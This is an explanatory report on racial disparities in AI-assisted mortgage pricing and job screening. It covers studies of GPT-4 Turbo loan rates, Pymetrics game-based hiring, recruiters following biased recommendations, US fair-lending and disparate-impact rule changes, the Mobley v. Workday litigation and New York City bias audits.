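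Bowen and colleagues matched HMDA records to 1,000 approved loans from Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, to obtain real credit scores and repayment records. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. When the prompt omitted race, GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates averaged 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, but the gap shrank to an insignificant 0.055 points after adjusting for credit risk. When the prompt stated the borrower's real race, the average gap was 0.68 points, and a significant gap remained after the adjustment.

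The extra charge therefore doesn't seem to reflect a difference in risk. However, like German Credit, the sample contains only approved loans. A sample of 1,000 loans could also miss a modest difference in late payments. The test concerns the borrower's own race, so it doesn't show whether a neighbourhood's minority share predicts default.

Researchers could distinguish the explanations by giving the model the information that the minority share might be a proxy for. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the minority versions and 50% of the White ones. The researchers would add the same credit score, recent growth in local house prices and local default rate to both versions. If adding house price growth alone closed the gap, the model had probably been using the minority share to judge the property. If the gap remained with all three figures present, property value and default risk would both be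 unlikely explanations.

Such a study would also need a control for numbers in general. Irrelevant details can affect a small model's decisions, so changing 15% to 85% might alter the outcome whatever the figure describes. The researchers could vary a neutral figure, such as the share of homes with gas heating, and check whether it has a comparable effect.

Even then, answers alone can't show which association a model used. Agarwal and colleagues leave the study of the models' representations to future work, and Bowen and colleagues also analysed only answers. As with competence in hiring, researchers with open models could test whether the gap closes when they cancel just the shift that the minority share causes along the representations' direction for default risk or property value. Measuring the shift alone would not be enough, because Tripathy and Buckmann found that names changed models'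 internal states without changing mortgage approvals.

### Fair lending rules on unequal effects

Until 2026, Regulation B allowed disparate impact claims against a lender whose practice had a discriminatory effect without adequate justification, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed this "effects test" and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such claims, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on July 21. By then, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intent.

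Two lawsuits challenge the change. Housing groups and two companies filed the first in Washington in May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments in that case will continue until January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

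Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this law does allow disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its own rules on such claims and leaving their interpretation to the courts. The proposal would not overturn the 2015 ruling. Claims can also be brought under state law, and fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

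The change matters for language models because an audit like Agarwal and colleagues' can show that a model refuses more applicants from minority neighbourhoods, but not that the lender who bought the model intended this. Intentional discrimination remains illegal under ECOA, so a lender that put an applicant's race in the prompt and acted on the answers would face a much clearer legal risk than one whose model inferred race from an address.

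## Four million applications to a deployed screening system

The audits of hiring models relied on invented or altered applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed the records of a screening system that employers were using. The records came from Pymetrics, which assessed applicants for other firms. They cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information but could not veto their findings.

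### From games to a recommendation

Pymetrics assessed applicants through 12 or 16 short online games, not résumés. The games were designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, Pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the classifiers recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

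The data don't show whom the employers interviewed or hired. But positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues think employers very probably rejected the applicants whom Pymetrics did not recommend.

Pymetrics also tried to remove group differences from its models. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact.

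### Pooled and per-position selection rates

Across all positions, Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at Pymetrics had published a similar result earlier.

The high overall selection rate makes the rule easier to pass. If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between 58.3% and 52.5% corresponds to a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. With the same shift, an employer who took only the top 10% would have a ratio of about 0.77. Some clients divided recommended applicants further, for example into "recommend" and "highly recommend", but the study covers only the cut-off at 0.5.

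US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. An invented example shows how pooling jobs can hide a disparity.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 150 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 15 of 50 (30%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 135 of 200 (67.5%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 1.17 |

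The system treats Black and white applicants alike for the warehouse job but fails the rule badly for the finance job. In the pooled figures, Black applicants seem to do better than white applicants because most Black applicants applied for the job that accepts most applicants.

For each racial group, Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested the positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated that they belonged to it. They counted a position as having adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule for that group and the difference was statistically significant. Of 772 positions with enough Black applicants, 136 met both conditions, and 82 (10.6%) still did after a correction for the number of positions tested. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883 positions (5.3%). Only six positions had adverse impact against Hispanic applicants and four against white applicants.

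These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. The shares of people who applied to at least one such position were higher, at 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* mistakenly reports the shares of applications, rounded to 26% and 15%, as shares of applicants.

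If Pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications, a gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the gap was 25 points. Spread over all applications from Black applicants, however, the shortfall is only 7.5%, too small to bring the pooled ratio below four-fifths.

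The per-position results have two main weaknesses. Each comparison is with the group that has the highest selection rate, and when groups are small, the highest rate is partly luck. This exaggerates the gaps, and the correction for testing many positions does not fix it. The second weakness is that about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the affected applicants and positions. The percentages could be too high or too low, though, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

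### Unequal outcomes without any text

The models scored gameplay, not language, so a word-association test couldn't have been applied to them. The study therefore can't show whether stereotypes in text representations affect decisions, but it shows that a system can produce large differences between groups without using text representations at all. An employer can't rule out unequal outcomes by finding no stereotypes in a system's word vectors.

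Co-author Dan Jurafsky told Stanford University that the cause is unknown. One possibility is the training labels, as in the biography experiments. If an employer's current staff came mostly from one racial group, and groups differed slightly in how they played the games, the classifier could have learned to treat those differences as signs of suitability. Another possibility is that the constraint against adverse impact worked on Pymetrics' training data but not on later applicants.

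Researchers could investigate the first explanation by training a classifier to predict race from gameplay, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did when they predicted gender from biographies with explicit gender indicators removed. They could then check whether the gaps were larger at employers whose sample of current staff was less diverse.

The study has no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so it can't compare true positive rates. It also doesn't show how recruiters would have treated the same applicants without the system. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, nevertheless states that the tools "increase racial bias".

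### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, an applicant whom the vendor's models score badly may fail the screening at all of them. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days. Twelve of the games were the same for all positions, and 42 models served more than one employer.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from Pymetrics. If rejections had been independent across positions, at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that is about 21 people. Of all applicants, 84% applied only once.

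Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with the field experiment at 108 large US companies on which Gao and colleagues had based their audit. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the Pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

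The field experiment used invented résumés designed to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant may be rejected by every employer even if each judges independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, although it does not affect the finding of adverse impact.

They also had Pymetrics score a random sample of past applicants with 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Every person received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because people don't apply for every kind of job, the researchers then simulated applications only to models that shared applicants with those that had actually scored that person. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of receiving no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the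 decisions had been independent.

### Recruiters who follow biased advice

Employers often have a person review a program's recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased advice. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies.

In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations indicated each candidate's race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. Each remaining decision therefore included either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse.

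Participants completed the first task without advice. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group, and severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

To set the moderate level, Wilson and colleagues ranked résumés with the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested earlier. In the comparison of white and Black candidates for high-status jobs, white candidates made up 83.5% of the top tenth. The earlier study's headline figures did not give an effect size of this kind. However, the racial cues were stronger than in that study, because Black candidates' résumés named Black student associations as well as having typically Black names.

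The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured white candidates. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
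| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severely favours non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice almost exactly. They followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper.

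These percentages are shares of decisions, not of candidates. When severe advice favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants selected about 95% of the qualified white candidates and 55% of the qualified non-white ones, a ratio of 0.58. Moderate advice in the same direction gave a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios are below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Without advice, the ratio was 0.99.

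The advice was easy to follow because the four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants had little other reason to prefer one. A recruiter might resist advice to reject a much stronger candidate. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, although experience did not predict their decisions in an exploratory analysis.

Participants were sometimes influenced by advice even when they thought it was poor. When the advice severely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated it as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without advice.

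Half of the experiment tested whether taking an Implicit Association Test, which some employers use in bias training, would reduce bias. Some participants took the test, which measured their associations between race and status, before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. Taking it first raised the preference for Black candidates in high-status jobs by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. For Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% fall in the preference for them in low-status jobs.

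The evidence for this benefit is weak. Task order had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect also did not clearly depend on the advice, so it does not show that the test helped people resist biased recommendations in particular. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

### Evidence about outcomes in court

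To bring a disparate-impact claim under US employment law, applicants need evidence that outcomes, such as selection rates, differ between groups and that a particular selection practice caused the difference. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and necessary, and the applicants can then point to a less discriminatory alternative. A word-association score could help explain a disparity but would not show that one exists. Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate-impact claims, but private applicants still bring them.

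The most prominent current case is *Mobley v. Workday*. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Derek Mobley and four other applicants over forty say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were turned down almost every time without an interview. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, from May 2025, summarises these allegations and allows Mobley to invite others to join the age discrimination claim. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

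More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

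Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data do not include it. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little either way, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing. A useful test would compare selection rates by age for similar jobs at both groups of employers.

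One of the disputed features compares a résumé with a job posting, the same task Wilson and Caliskan gave to embedding models. Their results don't show how Workday's software treats applicants, since it may work differently from those models and each employer configures it.

### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require figures on age or disability, so a standard audit would not help settle Mobley's age claim.

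These audits measure outcomes, but they can miss disparities in individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's own example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers and positions. If an auditor pooled the Pymetrics data this way, the rates for men and women of the four main racial groups would range from 51.9% for Asian women to 58.3% for white men. The resulting ratio of 0.89 would not reveal the adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions.

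Compliance is another weakness, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law applies to their tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratios for each position. Auditors could have done this for Black applicants in fewer than half of the Pymetrics positions, because the other 974 had fewer than 30 applicants who identified as Black. For those positions, an auditor could combine several years of applications to the same position, or applications to closely similar positions at one employer, before pooling data across employers.
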